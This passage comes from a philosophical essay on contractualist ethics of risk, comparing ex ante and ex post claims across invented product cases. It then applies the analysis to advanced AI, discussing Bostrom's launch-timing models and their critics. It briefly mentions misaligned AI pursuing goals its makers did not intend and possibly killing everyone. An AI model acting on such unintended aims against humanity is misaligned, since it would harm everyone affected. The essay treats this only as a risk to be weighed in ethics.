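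Multiplying by the chance that someone dies makes almost no difference in SPREAD, because at least one user is practically certain to die. The strongest ex post claim against the product is therefore about $10 million, while the strongest ex ante claim is $40. A ban would cost each user $100, so if we compare claims one by one, the product is permissible on ex ante claims but wrong on ex post claims.

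### Bystanders under a flight path

Scanlon's 1998 book relied on ex post claims. He held that a low probability of harm does not weaken the eventual victim's objection, although it affects how much care others must take. On this view, we assess a principle that permits a risky activity by starting with the heaviest burden anyone would bear under it, and for many useful activities that burden is death.

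Sophia Reibetanz in 1998 and Elizabeth Ashford in 2003 raised a problem with judging by who ends up dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that goes back to Ashford. Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology, lives under a flight path, and debris from a passing plane kills him. If his death counts in full against a principle that permits flying, no passenger has nearly as strong an objection to a ban. With enough flights, somebody will eventually die this way, so on this reasoning air travel is wrong. The same reasoning would also rule out driving, building and most other things that people do in large numbers. Fried borrows John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for this result, because somebody could veto almost anything.

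Scanlon tried to avoid gridlock. He compared the rescue of Jones from the transmitter room with a project to build new transmission towers for better reception. The work will probably injure some builders as badly as the accident hurt Jones, yet Scanlon thought the project could go ahead with adequate precautions and the builders' consent. He reasoned that failing to prevent accidents differs from withholding help from someone who needs it. Fried suspects that the real difference is certainty, because we know that Jones is in pain but not which builders will be hurt. If she is right, Scanlon was already letting probability weaken the builders' claims. He later changed his mind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he and most other contractualists now favour either ex ante claims or a mixture of ex ante and ex post claims.

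The mixture is appealing because ex ante claims alone can give badly wrong answers. In one of Reibetanz's cases, a hundred workers are in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and Z will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If Z does nothing, exactly one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has a 1% chance of being injured, so each has an ex ante claim only a tenth as strong as Z's claim to avoid pneumonia. Judged by these claims alone, Z may leave the mine alone. Most people would say that Z should disarm it, since otherwise somebody will suffer the far worse harm.

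Reibetanz proposed counting a victim's harm in full when somebody is certain to suffer it, and otherwise discounting it by its improbability. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, objects that this makes too much depend on tiny possibilities. Suppose a coin toss will harm either Ann or Bob and benefit the other. One of them is certain to be harmed, so the harm counts in full. But a coin can land on its edge, and if nobody would be harmed then, the harm is no longer certain and we must judge by each person's chances. Similarly, there are about four chances in a billion billion that no user in SPREAD dies this year. On Reibetanz's rule, this tiny chance would reduce the strongest claim against the product from $10 million to $40.

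Multiplying the harm by the probability that anybody suffers it removes this sudden jump. But it does not make air travel permissible, because over many years of flying the probability that a plane kills some bystander is close to 1.

### Frick's vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick developed the fullest defence of ex ante claims. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless officials mass-produce one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die if officials choose it.

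Frick thinks that officials may choose the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. But he thinks they may not choose it if they know in advance which thousand children it would fail to protect. Each of those children would face certain death, and so has a far stronger claim than any child who would lose the use of a leg with the safer vaccine.

His argument for the riskier vaccine starts with a single child. Steuwer sets out the steps as follows.

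1. If only one child were ill, a sensible parent would choose the riskier vaccine for her, and nobody else's interests would count against it.
2. If a second child falls ill, he is in the same position. Vaccinating him does not affect the first child, so the same choice is right for both.
3. We can add children in this way until there are a million.
4. No step introduces a conflict between one child and another, so the riskier vaccine is right for all of them.

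Steuwer accepts this argument only where pure chance decides who dies. If a hidden trait determines which children the vaccine fails, one of the steps adds a child who is certain to die. That child's parents would refuse the vaccine if they knew, so Steuwer thinks we have grounds to object even though nobody can tell which child it is.

Anyone who relies on ex post claims must stop adding people at some point, even where pure chance decides who dies, because the probability that some child dies grows with each child added. In SPREAD, if two people use the product, the chance that somebody dies is 2 in 250,000. At $10 million per death, that comes to $80, less than the $100 that each user gains. With three users it comes to $120. On discounted ex post claims, the company may therefore sell the product to two people but not to three, although the third sale makes nobody's prospects worse.

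Steuwer draws a similar conclusion from a case in which a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger. A chemical can neutralise it but gives each resident a 1 in 40 million chance of death. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of any death is only a little over 1%, so the county might be allowed to use the chemical. For the whole state, with forty million residents, the chance is about 63%, so using it could be wrong. If every county chose the chemical, each would act permissibly, but the state would act wrongly by making the same choice for all of them.

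One reply is that counties should consider what they are doing together, since Scanlon tests general principles rather than single acts. But then a parent who chose the riskier vaccine for her only child would also act wrongly, because some other parents who followed the same principle would lose their children. This seems too implausible to accept for the sake of keeping ex post claims.

Relying on ex ante claims also has the awkward consequence that a lottery could make almost anything permissible, because a policy would only need to be in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose doctors can cure a disease that threatens a million people only by performing a fatal experiment on one of them, chosen at random. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, and everyone might gladly accept that risk.

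Frick rules this out with his Decomposition Test, which breaks a policy into the separate acts needed to carry it out and asks whether each act is justifiable to everyone at the time. Drawing lots passes, but experimenting on the person who loses fails, because by then she faces certain death and nothing in her own prospects makes up for it. The riskier vaccine passes because no official ever has to do something to a child that can be expected to harm that child. Norcross's imagined Texas law, under which the state picks two voters at random and executes them, also fails the test. In SPREAD, the test would require the company to withdraw a unit as soon as it learned that the unit was about to kill its owner.

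Kamm's judgments about ambulances fit the same pattern. She thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but may not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see, even if braking would mean that five patients die, because the risk is no longer in that pedestrian's interest. Fried finds this unstable, because the pedestrian consented to the policy when it was in her interest. Fried thinks we need a further argument for giving more authority to what she wants once she is in front of the ambulance.

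Frick can answer that the driver is deciding now, and that an earlier gamble does not permit him to run the pedestrian over. That is a good reason for the driver to brake. But it is harder to see why officials who foresee such deaths may ignore them when they set the speed limit. The strongest objection to ex ante claims starts from what officials already know.

### What we would choose if we knew

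Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, consider two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives both of them one of two medicines. One medicine leaves both boys considerably impaired. The other leaves one boy with excellent sight and the other severely impaired, and each has an even chance of being the lucky one. On a scale where excellent sight is worth 1, considerable impairment is worth 0.8 and severe impairment 0.65. The risky medicine gives each boy an expected value of

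½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825

which is better than 0.8. If Teresa goes by ex ante claims, she should choose it.

The opposing argument assumes that the worse off deserve some priority. If Teresa knew which boy would lose, she should give both boys the safer medicine, although this lowers the total from 1.65 to 1.6.

1. If the risky medicine would favour Adam, Teresa should choose the safer one for Bill's sake.
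2. If it would favour Bill, she should choose the safer one for Adam's sake.
3. It would favour one or the other.
4. So Teresa already knows what she would choose if she had all the facts, and she should choose it now.

The last step relies on what Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the Principle of Full Information, by which, if we know we would rightly prefer one option in every possible state of the world, we should prefer it now. They compare Teresa to Bill's guardian. A guardian who approves the risky medicine only because he does not know that Bill will lose cannot justify that choice to Bill. If Teresa could easily find out who would lose, she would be wrong not to do so.

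The argument challenges Frick's two judgments about the vaccines. He agrees that officials should choose the safer vaccine if they know which thousand children would die from the virus. Even without the names, they know that about a thousand will die, and they would make the same choice whichever thousand it was. Learning the names should not change their minds about how many children will die or what a death is like.

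Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their reasoning to breast cancer screening. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Without routine screening, more women would die early of undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that officials responsible for fairness in health should consider moving money from other services to make screening less burdensome, even if this made every woman's prospects slightly worse overall, because it would prevent early deaths.

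Frick's argument from a single child and the Principle of Full Information are both plausible, but they cannot both hold without exception. I doubt anyone would find either easy to give up. For hazardous products, though, three features of the principle limit its force.

The principle applies only when we would make the same choice in every possible state of the world. Strictly, that excludes SPREAD, because there is a tiny chance that nobody dies, in which case the product would have been worth having. Defenders of the principle have to extend it to near-certainties, which is reasonable but makes it less like a simple rule of logic. The authors also accept that people's own wishes should settle the choices they have a right to make. Buying a risky product is usually such a choice, so the argument is weaker against a company that sells to informed adults than against officials who put the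 same substance in the water supply. The principle also gives no guidance when everyone's fate is the same, as in SHARED.

### Doomed or unlucky

A person's probability of dying can depend on who is estimating it. Steuwer discusses a case, devised by Otsuka in 2015, in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. Under the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The second will release dust over California that will kill exactly one of its forty million people, someone with an unidentified genetic predisposition. Each Californian seems to have a 1 in 40 million chance of death, which gives them a trivial ex ante claim compared with that of Bob, who is certain to lose a leg. Yet most people would spare the Californian's life.

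Steuwer thinks that ex ante claims can support this answer. The person with the predisposition already exists, and the dust is certain to kill her. Only our ignorance makes her risk look tiny, so her claim should count in full. In Otsuka's next case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will kill one Californian by pure chance. Otsuka would still let Bob lose his leg. Steuwer would not, because before the wheel spins it is not yet true of any particular person that she will die, so nobody has a claim strong enough to justify Bob's sacrifice.

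Steuwer calls the victim of the dust doomed and the victim of the wheel unlucky. The unlucky victim has a weaker complaint because things really could have gone well for her. To support the distinction, Steuwer retells a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an air base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights with extra bombs, and sparing the rest, would have raised the survival rate to one in two, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer says the plan would have been no better if nobody had known which planes lacked the fuel to return. Nir Eyal suggests instead that people dislike the plan because the commanders would be killing their own pilots. Steuwer replies that it would seem just as bad to let the planes fly on after a saboteur had emptied some of their tanks.

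If the deaths in SPREAD come from a hidden allergy, then on this view forty doomed users have claims of $10 million each, and selling the product is wrong. If they come from random failures, each user's claim is $40. Perry's argument about the toxin and the workers relied on the same distinction. But few real accidents are random in the required sense. Whether a brake fails may depend entirely on a flaw already in the metal, and if earlier facts determine everything that happens, every eventual victim was doomed. Steuwer's view would then forbid much of what ex post claims forbid. The view seems more defensible as a reason to look for hidden victims, by testing for the allergy before selling the product, than as a test of which useful activities to ban.

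### Ordinary risks and the return of totals

Fried argues that contractualists cannot find a stable position between ex post and ex ante claims. Relying on ex post claims would forbid nearly everything, while relying on ex ante claims would permit roughly what a benefit-cost analysis would, at least where people face similar risks and share similarly in the benefits. In SPREAD, each user has an expected net gain of $60, so the total for ten million users is also positive. If the total were negative, each user would expect an equal share of the loss. Contractualists who judge ordinary risks by each person's prospects therefore permit what aggregation permits.

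She also doubts that contractualists can avoid the problem by treating harms that are certain differently from risks of harm. No act is certain to harm anyone, since even a loaded gun held to someone's head may misfire. And how certain a harm looks depends on how many acts we consider together. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million, we can describe the same programme for ten million people as a tiny risk to each or as about ten deaths.

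Frick's subtitle, *How to count the numbers without aggregating*, suggests the answer. Officials who choose the riskier vaccine can give each child's parents a reason that concerns only that child, and they never have to tell anyone that benefits to other people justify her loss. Fried grants that reaching the same conclusion for a different reason may matter, but she asks whether contractualists would ever decide differently.

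They would in CONCENTRATED. Fried accepts that a theory can depart from totals in a worthwhile way when some people face much greater risks than others, though she thinks such cases are the exception, at least for bodily harm. She underrates how often risks fall unevenly. Waisman's point about factory neighbours and the history of cotton dust both concern people who bore much more of the danger than those who benefited. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes the related point that we cannot always break down routine activities, as Frick breaks down the vaccination, into separate gambles with the same risk for everybody.

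### Small chances and limited aggregation

Uneven risks also cause trouble for ex ante claims if we compare the claims strictly one by one. Suppose a machine gives its owner $100 a year and exposes ten million bystanders to a 1 in 250,000 risk of death. The owner's claim is $100 and each bystander's is $40, so the owner wins, although the machine will kill about forty people. Any plausible use of ex ante claims must let us add up the bystanders' claims.

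Limited aggregation allows this, because $40 and $100 are close enough in size. But it was designed for harms that are certain to happen, and it is difficult to extend to risk. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar accepts that no number of headaches outweighs a life. But as the person's chance of dying falls, to 1 in 10,000 or lower, he thinks we should at some point prevent the headaches instead. He also thinks it is permissible to drive to the shop for popcorn, although the driver might kill somebody. Yet if enough people make enough of these trips, one of them will eventually kill somebody for the sake of popcorn. Lazar asks whether allowing small risks of death for minor benefits means giving up the protection of life in the long run.

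His answer builds on Voorhoeve's test, which compares what one person would have to give up with one other person's claim. Lazar thinks we can also owe sacrifices to groups. Someone might have to give up saving both his legs to spare enough other people the loss of one leg each, but never to spare others a headache, no matter how many would get one. Lazar finds this even more plausible for risks. The machine's owner, for example, might be free to keep his $100 if keeping it put only one stranger at a 1 in 250,000 risk, but he clearly has to give it up when ten million people face that risk.

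Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, shows that anyone who accepts limited aggregation still has to choose between ex ante and ex post claims. In the example, you are on a ship with medicine for three islands. Without it, one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm, and losing an arm is relevant to dying, but losing a finger is not relevant to dying. When two groups' harms are relevant to each other, the larger group outweighs the smaller. Because of fog, you know only that your ship is in one of three equally likely positions. From each position you can reach either a near island or a far one, but going to the far one means a delay that is stressful for the people waiting.

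| Position | Near island | Far island | Island favoured by limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (one life) | B (1,000 arms) | B, the far one |
| 2 | B (1,000 arms) | C (1,000,000 fingers) | C, the far one |
| 3 | C (1,000,000 fingers) | A (one life) | A, the far one |

Wherever you are, limited aggregation favours the far island, so it seems you should sail there without waiting for the fog to lift. But every islander has a one in three chance of rescue whichever rule you follow, and if you always sail to the far island, those you rescue have to wait. So all the islanders would vote for the near island. Someone who always aggregates avoids the conflict, because in position 3 she would save the million fingers.

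Kowalczyk sets out two versions of limited aggregation. In the ex ante version, we work out each person's expected harm and add up those that are relevant to the largest expected harm, which means the ship should go to the near island. In the ex post version, we add up the relevant harms in each possible outcome and then average the totals, which means it should go to the far one. Kowalczyk leaves the choice open and warns that mixed views such as Lazar's may have the problems of both. The puzzle is a reason to doubt limited aggregation, but the islanders' unanimous vote seems to me a better guide than the table's last column, because the captain is supposed to be serving the islanders, whose lives and limbs are at stake.

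### The four cases

The table applies both kinds of claim to the four distributions, with each death counted as a $10 million loss. The ex post figures multiply the harm by the probability that someone suffers it. In every case, the strongest claim for the product is a user's gain of $100.

| Case | Strongest ex ante claim against | Ex ante verdict | Strongest ex post claim against | Ex post verdict |
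|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPREAD | $10 million × 1/250,000 = $40 | Passes | $10 million × almost 1 = about $10 million | Fails |
| CONCENTRATED | $10 million × 4% = $400,000 | Fails | $10 million × almost 1 = about $10 million | Fails |
| NAMED | $10 million × 1 = $10 million | Fails | $10 million × 1 = $10 million | Fails |
| SHARED | $10 million × 1/250,000 = $40 | Passes | $10 million × 1/250,000 = $40 | Passes |

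In NAMED, ex ante and ex post claims are the same because nothing is left to chance. In CONCENTRATED they differ in size, but even a worker's ex ante claim is 4,000 times a user's gain. The two would be equal only if her risk fell from 4% to 1 in 100,000. This gives ex ante theorists a threshold of the kind Nozick looked for, although it rises and falls with the size of the benefit. If the company pays each worker $400,000 and she freely accepts, she no longer has an ex ante claim against it, but the forty or so who die still have ex post claims of nearly $10 million each.

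SPREAD is the only one of the four cases on which the approaches disagree. The argument for permitting it is good if the users know the risk, choose the product themselves and have no hidden condition that marks some of them out beforehand. The defender can then give each user a reason based on her own life, and a ban would deny all of them a gamble that each has good reason to take. If officials impose the product on people who cannot refuse it, the argument from full information is stronger.

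The approaches agree about SHARED because its users live or die together, so the probability that someone dies is the same as each user's own probability of dying. In SPREAD, ten million separate chances of 1 in 250,000 make it nearly certain that someone dies. Steuwer shows how shared risk works with a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all forty million Californians and otherwise harms nobody. Whichever Californian we imagine as the worst off has the same tiny chance of death as everyone else.

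Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument does not count against SHARED either. With full information, we would ban the product if it was going to kill everyone and otherwise permit it. Since we don't yet know which we would choose, their principle does not settle the case, and they think it reasonable in such cases to go by people's prospects. Someone who gave every possible death full weight, however unlikely, would still forbid SHARED, but she would also have to forbid anything else that might kill somebody.

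Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends a rule that gives the same verdicts as the table's ex post column. The rule takes the strongest complaint against each option in every possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and selects the option with the weaker expected complaint. In SHARED, the expected complaint is about $100 against a ban and $40 against permitting the product, so the rule favors permitting it.

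Steuwer thinks this agreement about SHARED is a problem for ex post theorists. They usually hold that forty expected deaths should matter equally however the risk is arranged, yet they forbid SPREAD and permit SHARED. To forbid both, they would have to add up ten million claims of $40 each, and then it is hard to see why they should not also add up the disappointments of a hundred million football viewers against Jones. They could reply that even a tiny risk of death is more serious than missing fifteen minutes of football. But ex ante theorists can say that too, and people treat many risks of that size as trivial, such as the risk of calling an ambulance.

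Neither approach gives extra weight to the fact that SHARED could kill a whole population at once. Each person's claim concerns only her own death, so it is no stronger when everybody she knows would die with her, unless we count that as a further loss to her. The claims of the ten million also leave out the loss of whatever their community would have gone on to do. This omission matters a great deal if the population at risk is all of humanity, as some people fear with advanced AI.

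The agreement also depends on everyone who bears the risk getting the benefit. Suppose ten million bystanders face the same risk of death as the users but gain nothing. Each bystander has a claim of $40. Compared one by one, a user's claim is still stronger. If the claims are added together, the users' combined net gain of $600 million outweighs the bystanders' combined loss of $400 million. With twice as many bystanders, the combined loss would be $800 million and would outweigh the users' gain.

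## Whether these views forbid risking deaths for the benefits of AI

SHARED is an invented case, but some researchers fear that advanced AI will confront everybody with a real one. They expect companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which could cure most diseases and make people much richer. It could also kill everyone if its goals conflicted with human survival. In a smaller disaster, terrorists might use AI to design a virus that kills a million people while everybody else still enjoys the benefits of AI.

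People who want to go ahead despite these dangers use three arguments, which are easy to confuse:

- AI's total benefits exceed its total harms.
- Each person now alive can expect to gain, even after allowing for the chance that AI kills them.
- Delay lets people die whom AI could have saved.

The claim about totals is a net-benefit defence, so every objection to adding up different people's gains and losses applies to it. The claim about each person's prospects doesn't add anything up across people, so the separateness of persons is a weaker objection to it. The claim about delay is about a conflict between people who would die if AI's benefits were delayed and people who would be put at risk if AI were rushed.

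### Growth against extinction

Company leaders can appeal to AI's total benefits without calculating them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes two essays by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the first, from 2024, Amodei looks forward to a century's worth of scientific progress in a decade. In the recent sequel, he lists ways AI could go terribly wrong, including misuse and systems that pursue aims nobody intended, but he still insists on developing more capable AI.

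The economist Charles Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, that AI's developers and investors acknowledge that it could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His paper *The AI Dilemma* (2024) asks when we should continue the rapid progress of AI and when we should stop. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) summarises the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

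A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner multiplies the chance that humanity survives until the AI is switched off by the well-being people will get from a year of life at their income then. If a death counts as a $10 million loss and the victim had 40 years left, each lost year is worth $250,000, or five times a yearly consumption of $50,000, so we can set the well-being of a year at today's income to 5. In the table, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's.

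| What each doubling of income adds | Well-being of a year | Best time to run the AI | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount every time | 5 + ln *c* | 50 years | 39% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 6 − 1/*c* | 6 years | 6% |

If each doubling of wealth adds half as much as the one before, no amount of wealth can make a year more than a fifth better than it is today, so the planner has little to gain by risking extinction. That limit doesn't apply to longer lives, and according to Bostrom, Jones's planner tolerates a much greater risk of extinction if AI also reduces mortality.

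Rawls would object that the planner treats society as one person. The objection has little effect in this example because everyone gets the same growth and runs the same risk, so each person's prospects match those of society as a whole. It would matter more if the growth went mainly to people who were already rich.

Some versions of the argument count gains to beings who aren't human. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being would have to count the pleasure of sentient AIs, and that enough happy AIs could outweigh the end of humanity. The essay cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. It gives no basis for the figure and concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.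 Still, the separateness objection applies fully here, because the humans who died would get none of the gains.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom asks only what would be best for people who already exist, leaving future generations and digital minds out of his calculation. About 170,000 of these people die every day, and all of them will die within decades. He therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

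His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. It makes three main assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 more years to live. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30.
- If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person lives for another 1,400 years on average.
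- If the launch fails, everybody dies at once.

With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. In general the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of expected years without superintelligence to expected years after a success. If success adds only 20 years, it is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also multiplies each side by a weight for quality of life, so a better life after the launch raises the threshold further.

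These figures treat a year in the distant future as worth as much as next year. Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom considers two adjustments. One discounts later years by 3% for each year of delay, to reflect people's preference for having good things sooner. The other makes each extra year worth less the longer a life already is, as people seem to think when they refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying now. He uses both in his models of when to launch. Applied separately to the simple choice between now and never, they give these thresholds:

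| How years count | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 97% | 33% |
| Extra years worth less in a longer life | 93% | 26% |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 15% |

Discounting future years makes the largest difference because most of the 1,400 years are centuries away. Someone who mildly prefers the near future should therefore reject gambles that seem acceptable under the 97% figure, though she might still accept a very large risk.

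Launching now or never is also not the only choice, since researchers may be able to make AI safer if they have more time. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of failure shrinks by a fixed proportion every year while people keep dying of other causes. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch, *m*₁ the rate after a success, and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks, the model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

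(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Suppose the risk shrinks by 10% a year. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk falls to about 19%. That takes a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%. If it starts below 19%, they should not wait.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a company has built such a system, when researchers can examine it directly. In that version of the model, it's often best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

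He cautions that the models leave out future generations and do not on their own support any particular policy. He adds that nobody controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. He also notes that a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, might not kill everyone.

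### The old and the young

Bostrom acknowledges that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough for a later one. He doesn't give separate thresholds for each age, but we can calculate them from his formulas by assuming that a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 85-year-old has 6. The last column assumes that the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, and that success brings 1,400 years of life.

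| Person | Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk if success brings 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 96% | 25% | About 13 years |
| Average person | 40 | 97% | 33% | About 9 years |
| 85-year-old | 6 | 99.6% | 77% | None |

If success brought 1,400 years, the three would hardly disagree about whether to launch but would disagree sharply about when. If it added only 20 years, they would disagree about both.

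The table probably understates how long young people should want to wait. The timing model assumes each person's death rate is constant, which gives a 20-year-old with 60 years left a 1.7% chance of dying each year. Bostrom's own figure for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries is 0.05% to 0.08%. At that rate, such a person would have roughly a 1% chance of dying during a ten-year wait, while the risk from AI would fall from 50% to about 17%.

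The same simplification affects the result for the whole population. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the roughly eight billion people alive. The rate in the model is 2.5%. With the actual rate, the risk at which people should launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the right figure is probably somewhat higher, but the model still seems to exaggerate the harm of a short delay.

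Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay before launch, since people with few years left are badly off. One reply is that the old have already had their share of life, while a 20-year-old who died in a failed launch would not get hers. Bostrom considers a version of this reply, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the launch is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

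This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a 90-year-old's claim to another 20 years is as strong as a 20-year-old's claim to reach 40. Many people would favour the 20-year-old if only one of them could have the extra 20 years.

### Objections to the calculation

Häggström first objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only people now alive. Häggström cares about future generations, as do many others, but Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only the living. Bostrom argues that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their parents roughly cancel out. That may be right about timing within families, but it leaves out a grandmother's wish that her family and country outlast her.

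He also objects that the calculation measures years and their quality but leaves out what people want. He suspects that the highest risk of AI catastrophe an average person would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000 is well below 1%. He cites no survey, but a person may reasonably refuse to gamble a life she values for one she can hardly imagine, and the 3% discount rate only partly represents her reasons.

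Some readers who discussed the paper online asked why it mainly compared superintelligence with today's mortality, when ordinary medical research might extend lives with far less danger. Bostrom does model a sharp drop in mortality before the launch, and finds that it would justify a longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely that drop is. Others pointed out that the worst outcome might be worse than death, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else permanently. If so, the threshold of acceptable risk would fall, because failure would be worse for people than losing their remaining years.

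One reader's example shows most clearly how the calculation bears on the separateness of persons. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. The reader imagined a deal that kills 97% of humanity for certain and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Each person could then expect 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they could expect without the deal, so the simple model favours it, but almost everyone would find it monstrous. The reader added that a 97% chance of killing everybody is worse than the deal if we care at all about the future, since the deal leaves survivors who can have descendants.

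Bostrom answered that his model was meant only to identify when launching raises life expectancy, not to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also noted that such a lottery would leave people with radically unequal outcomes, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

His answer fits the contrast between ex ante and ex post claims. If the 97% who die are chosen at random, each person's prospects are the same as under a shared 97% risk that everyone dies, so ex ante claims are equal. But the deal gives billions of people the complaint that others are living on because they died, which nobody could make after a shared catastrophe. This explains why the deal is horrible, but it doesn't show that the shared gamble is permissible. The reader's point about survivors still stands for anyone who gives weight to what would come after us.

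### When AI kills some people and others benefit

Most of the possible harm from AI may fall on only some people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI raises the incomes of eight billion people by $250 each and leads to 100,000 deaths a year through accidents and attacks. The gains come to $2 trillion and the deaths count as a $1 trillion loss, so a net-benefit defence succeeds. But some people die while others gain, as in the original product cases, so the separateness objection applies in full.

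If the dangers and benefits fell evenly, the defender could still make the case without adding up benefits across people. Each person would face a 1 in 80,000 risk of death, which is valued at $125 if a death is valued at $10 million, and would gain $250. This is SPREAD on a larger scale, and a view based on ex ante claims would permit it. Unlike the users in SPREAD, people can't avoid the risk by not buying the product, and anyone who relies on ex post claims would object to about 100,000 deaths for the sake of $250 per person.

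Access to the benefits will probably be uneven. Suppose that two billion people gain $1,000 each and the other six billion gain nothing. The total is the same, but three-quarters of those exposed run a risk for other people's profit. On Nozick's view, the gainers would owe $125 to each person who gains nothing, or $750 billion in all. They could afford it, since each would still be $500 ahead after paying her share and allowing for her own risk, but a surplus large enough to cover the compensation does not mean that anyone has paid it.

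The kind of benefit also matters. Under limited aggregation, small gains in wealth are not relevant to a death, so $250 each cannot justify the 100,000 deaths once we know that particular people will die. Some gains in income are more serious. For a family living on $700 a year, $250 may pay for food or medicine, and a defender could count that as relevant. Cures are the strongest case, because a patient who will die without a treatment has a claim as serious as that of someone AI would kill.

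If the same AI prevented 300,000 deaths from cancer, limited aggregation would allow the claims of the people it saved to be weighed against those of the 100,000, and the larger number could outweigh the smaller. Norcross and other aggregationists would also count the income, but the cures would be enough to justify the AI without it. Taurek would deny that the larger number matters in itself, though he could accept a policy that improved each person's chance of survival.

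This alone does not permit a company to cause the deaths, because the company would be endangering people, as in CONCENTRATED, and Nozick would require their consent no matter how many patients it cured. The consent requirement is weaker for a small risk that falls on everyone, which people may have reason to accept from one another, as they do with driving. The requirement is much stronger if the company knows that the system will harm a particular group.

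Defenders of AI therefore need to show that its expected cures alone outweigh the deaths, without adding in its expected profits, and that people could not have those cures without the danger. A medical AI that can design drugs but cannot act on its own might deliver many of the same cures. If so, a more dangerous system would cause additional deaths in return for mostly convenience and wealth.

### When everyone would die together

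If AI kills either nobody or everybody, the case resembles SHARED. A defender of launching it can then give each person a reason based on her own life, provided that the risk is low enough and she will get the benefits. Critics who say that such a launch sacrifices some people for others are wrong about this case, at least if the benefits are equal.

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro asks how safe an AI would be if it followed various moral theories. One of his answers raises a difficulty for anyone who takes the separateness of persons to mean that numbers never count. He argues that Taurek's view gives no special weight to a catastrophe, since on that view many deaths are no worse than one. He adds that in a choice between extinction and the loss of half the population, even a lottery weighted by the size of each group would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

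The example is less damaging than it looks. If the half who would die in the smaller disaster would also die in the larger one, preventing extinction benefits the other half and makes nobody worse off. Taurek accepted that a rescuer should help two people rather than only one of them, so he could prefer the smaller disaster without adding up deaths. The difficulty remains when saving one group means losing a different one. As D'Alessandro notes, limited aggregation avoids this difficulty because it allows harms of the same kind to add up.

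Even where nobody's death pays for anyone else's life, three grounds for complaint remain.

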